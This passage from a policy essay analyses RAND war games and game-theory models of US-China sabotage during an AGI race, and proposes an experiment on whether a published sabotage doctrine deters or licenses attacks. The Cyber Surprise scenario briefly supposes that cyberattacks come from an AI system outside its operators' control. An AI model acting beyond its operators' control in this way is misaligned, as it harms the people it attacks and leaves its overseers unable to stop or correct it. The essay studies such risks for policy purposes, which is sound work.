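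An earlier series of RAND exercises, called "Cyber Surprise", included players who wanted to attack. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter's account of the series, describes six sessions in 2025 with RAND analysts, outside experts and, in some cases, former senior national-security officials. They played the cabinet-level committee that advises the American president in emergencies. In the scenario, American spies learn that China has an AI system, LING MAO, that automates software engineering, including the repair of security flaws. The United States starts to lose its long-standing access to Chinese networks. Over the next week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturing, banking and telecommunications, and Taiwan suffers severe disruption just before a typhoon. The evidence points towards Beijing, but the culprit could also be a third party or an AI system outside its operators'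 control.

Many players argued for sabotaging the Chinese system or for using the remaining access before it vanished. Some suggested stealing the model. Several described the choice as "use it or lose it", although they had no reliable intelligence on what the system could do or how advanced comparable American models were. Their reasoning resembles Israel's argument about a last window of opportunity, except that here the window depended on the attacker's own access to the target.

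LING MAO wrote and repaired code, which falls well short of fully autonomous AI research. A doctrine whose only trigger was intelligence recursion would therefore have given these players no grounds for sabotage, while one that named a "decisive advantage" would have given them those grounds. This would make the scenario a hard test of whether a published limit holds back officials who badly want to act. The players asked for clearer playbooks before such a crisis, but for protecting infrastructure, managing economic disruption and working with allies. Their request supports settling some decisions in advance, as the exercise Stokes recommended in his CNAS report would do, but it does not support publishing them.

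Beliefs about the stakes seem to matter a great deal. In another RAND exercise, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), players who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response. A RAND analysis that did not involve a game, as quoted in the newsletter Import AI, similarly found that a preventive attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever develops it first.

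A government justifying a sabotage doctrine would have to argue for those beliefs in public. If its officials and rivals came to share them, an attack could become more likely even if the legal argument convinced nobody. Import AI describes a similar dilemma in briefing policymakers about powerful AI, because keeping them ignorant seems wrong but informing them might frighten them into attacking.

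In these RAND exercises the players advised only the American government and the rival was scripted, so they can show how a would-be attacker reasons but not whether a rival would be deterred. Intelligence Rising, a game developed outside RAND, puts live players on several sides, typically four teams representing governments and technology firms. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's developers found that governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". They also found that firms often stressed safety to governments while neglecting it internally. A rival government would therefore have reason to doubt a laboratory's assurance that it was staying within a set limit.

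Another set of games put players in the position of the victim. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven two-hour sessions held between June 2025 and April 2026, with former federal officials among the players. In the scenario, China exploits American anger about AI and lost jobs, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to identify who was responsible in time to respond, because protest, foreign influence, hacking and physical attack overlapped. This modestly supports the assumption, made in the example of the ten alarms, that covert attacks often go unexposed.

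How often players attack in a war game is a poor guide to how often governments would attack. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, an article in the defence publication War on the Rocks, observe that war games usually have few runs and poor control groups. Players' backgrounds and moods also differ from one session to the next, and games push players towards action more than real life does. People who have set aside an afternoon to play probably want to do more than issue diplomatic statements.

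### Why both sides sabotage in a single round

Formal models avoid the problem of bored players because their results follow from the payoffs. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of games between the United States and China, starting with a Prisoner's Dilemma played once. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage, meaning that each state does better by sabotaging its rival whatever the rival does.

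The payoffs below are invented but have the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma. The first number in each box is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese one.

| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **United States cooperates** | 10, 10 | 2, 12 |
| **United States sabotages** | 12, 2 | 4, 4 |

In this game, the United States gets 2 more from sabotage than from cooperation, whatever China does. If China cooperates, the United States gets 12 from sabotage and 10 from cooperation. If China sabotages, the United States gets 4 from sabotage and 2 from cooperation. China faces the same payoffs, so both sabotage and each gets 4, although each would have got 10 if both had cooperated.

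Root then adds repeated rounds, the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, and destabilising "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce. Each addition makes the competition worse, even repetition, which often helps players cooperate because cheats can expect to be punished in later rounds. But a state that won a decisive lead in one round might never face a rival still able to punish it.

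### When restraint becomes rational

In Root's last model, the two states can cooperate on nonproliferation once they also face cumulative dangers such as misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of the technology. The law professors Martin and Kelly (2026) go further in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, arguing in Just Security that mutual restraint on frontier AI development is the rational choice for each state.

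Shared danger leads from one conclusion to the other only if a state's own restraint reduces that danger. The next table shows the American payoffs in the same game after subtracting the loss from a disaster, which would fall on both countries. China's payoffs mirror them.

| Loss from disaster | Both cooperate | US alone sabotages | China alone sabotages | Both sabotage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
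| None | 10 | 12 | 2 | 4 | Both sabotage |
| 6, whatever anyone does | 4 | 6 | −4 | −2 | Both sabotage |
| 3 if one state sabotages, 4 if both do | 10 | 9 | −1 | 0 | Both cooperate, or both sabotage |
| 3 if one state sabotages, 6 if both do | 10 | 9 | −1 | −2 | Both cooperate |

The loss of 6 that nobody can influence changes every number and no decision. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of the AGI race, shows the same thing by comparison with nuclear weapons. Suppose a first strike succeeds with probability π and wins a prize *V*, while failure brings destruction *D*, and acting costs *I* in any case. If waiting preserves the peace and is worth about zero, a state should strike only when the prize exceeds

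*V*\* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π.

With *I* at 10 and π at 0.8, the prize must be worth at least 37.5 when *D* is 100 and 262.5 when *D* is 1,000, so peace is safer when war would be more destructive.

In the model's AGI race, a state doesn't make a catastrophe less likely by waiting, because its rival may cause one anyway. If π is now the chance that the project ends well whoever runs it, the expected loss is the same whether the state races or waits, so it cancels out. The threshold is then *I*/π, or 12.5, whether *D* is 100 or 1,000, so a government that expects a far worse catastrophe is no more cautious about racing.

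The last two rows of the table assume that sabotage adds to the danger, perhaps because a state under attack cuts corners on safety. In the final row, the added danger is so large that cooperation is best whatever the other state does, which is the strongest form Martin and Kelly's conclusion could take. In the row above it, cooperation is best only for a state that expects the other to cooperate. If the United States thinks the other state will cooperate with probability *t*, cooperating is worth 11*t* − 1 and sabotage is worth 9*t*, so it should cooperate only when *t* is above one half.

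In their second article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly argue that states can limit frontier AI in ways that others can verify and independently audit. If so, inspection would let each government base *t* on evidence. Mazarr's proposed pledges not to pre-empt would also be meant to raise *t*, but they would raise it less if neither side could check them.

Root's conclusion also concerns a different choice, whether to sabotage a rival, while Martin and Kelly's concerns whether to hold back one's own development. An earlier RAND report models a choice closer to theirs, whether to accelerate towards AGI, by weighing first-mover gains against the risks of uncontrolled AI, new weapons in the hands of non-experts and war between great powers. According to RAND's newsletter, the two governments could race for fear of giving the other a decisive edge, or decide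 that the risks outweigh the advantage and cooperate. A government could consistently accept both Root's conclusion and Martin and Kelly's by restraining its own laboratories and sabotaging a rival that refused to do the same, and MAIM depends on something like that combination.

### Where a declared doctrine would enter

Root's additions don't include an announcement or a legal cost, but either could go into the same game. The simplest change is to subtract the political cost of striking from the payoff for sabotage. In the first payoff table, a state always gains 2 by sabotaging, so any political cost above 2 prevents it. If the cost is 3, neither state sabotages and each gets 10. If both then adopt a doctrine that other governments half accept, and the cost falls to 1, both sabotage and each ends up with 3, so the only effect of the legal reason in this example is to license attacks.

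The two-choice game understates what a doctrine can do, because it has no line for the rival to cross. In a fuller version, the rival moves first and decides whether to start a forbidden project, which would raise its payoff from 10 to 12 if nobody interfered. Sabotage would cut the rival's payoff to 2 and give the attacker 2, minus a political penalty. Without a doctrine, the penalty is 3, so sabotage would leave the attacker worse off and the rival goes ahead safely. A precise doctrine lowers the penalty to 1 if the rival has crossed the line and raises it to 5 if it has not. The rival then expects sabotage if it crosses, so it stays within the line and no attack takes place. This game assumes perfect intelligence, and the earlier example of a rival weighing threat against assurance showed how quickly mistakes undo such a result.

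An announcement can also change what each side expects of the other. In the third row of the table of disasters, suppose the United States thinks China is 45% likely to cooperate, which is slightly too low for cooperation to be the better choice. If China publishes a doctrine with a convincing assurance and the American estimate rises to 60%, cooperation is worth 5.6 and sabotage 5.4. If American officials instead read the document as preparation for an attack and lower their estimate to 30%, sabotage is worth 2.7 and cooperation 2.3. A threat with no legal justification could also have either effect, so the justification would help only if it made the assurance easier to believe.

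In the model of catastrophic risk, the race is dangerous partly because nobody can credibly threaten a second strike. A doctrine that threatens sabotage might partly replace that threat. If each state's project faced a 50% chance of sabotage, and a sabotaged project neither won the prize nor caused a disaster, the threshold for racing would double from 12.5 to 25. Sabotage would reduce the expected gain from racing, but the threshold would still not depend on *D*, and neither government would care more about the catastrophe.

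### A game that would test a doctrine

A test could randomly assign groups of players to three versions of one game, matching the first three conditions of the survey design in the previous section: silence, a bare threat that names a trigger, and the same threat with a legal reason. The legal reason would include a promise to attack *only* if the rival meets the trigger.

The players would inherit the announcement from an earlier government. Because it would be assigned at random, fear could not cause both the doctrine and the attack, as it may have in the historical cases.

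Each group would need four teams. The rival decides each round how much of its AI research to automate and whether to admit inspectors. The announcing state receives intelligence that is wrong at a rate the umpires set, and can do nothing, sabotage covertly, attack openly or launch a strike. An allied government decides whether to back an attack, stay silent or impose sanctions, so the announcing state has someone to persuade with its legal justification. A fourth state with its own grievance can cite the doctrine to justify an attack. The umpires know what the rival is really doing, so they could count mistaken attacks, which historians usually can't.

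The records would supply every term in the formula for expected attacks:

| Term | What the umpires count | Sign of restraint | Sign of licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | Rivals that cross the line | Falls | |
| *q* | Attacks on rivals that crossed | | Rises |
| *s* | Attacks on rivals that stayed within it | Falls | Rises, if players stretch the trigger |
| *c* | Attacks by the fourth state that cite the doctrine | | Rises |

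The number of games needed is a serious obstacle. In the invented figures used with that formula, a legal reason cuts *p* from 0.6 to 0.4 and doubles *q* from 0.3 to 0.6. Detecting the change in *p* reliably would take about 100 games in each version. Detecting the change in *q* would take about 42 rivals that crossed the line in each version, which means about 70 games with the bare threat and 105 with the legal reason. The fall in *s* from 0.1 to 0.05 is much harder to detect because attacks on compliant rivals are rare. It would take more than 400 compliant rivals in each version, which means over 1,000 games with the bare threat alone. A realistic experiment would therefore probably miss the effect that matters most to a rival, the effect on whether the announcing state keeps its promise.

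War games push players towards action, but this bias would affect every version of the game, so the versions could still be compared. If nearly every team attacked in the version without a doctrine, however, adding a legal justification could hardly raise the rate. A pilot would show whether the designers needed to give attacks more severe consequences.

AI players could make it possible to run many games cheaply. League and Dawson used them in a war game between two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. But according to the title of their article, nobody yet knows where AI players' escalation comes from, so a difference between versions of the game might reflect the text a model learned from rather than how officials think. Games with AI players would be more useful for finding flaws in the rules before people play.

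A smaller test could use the Cyber Surprise scenario almost unchanged. Half the groups would be told that the United States had published a doctrine limiting sabotage to cases of intelligence recursion, and the other half would not be told of any doctrine. China's moves could be scripted, because only the would-be attacker is under study. If half the groups without a doctrine chose sabotage and only a fifth of those with one did, about 40 sessions of each kind would be enough to detect the difference, compared with the six sessions in the original series.
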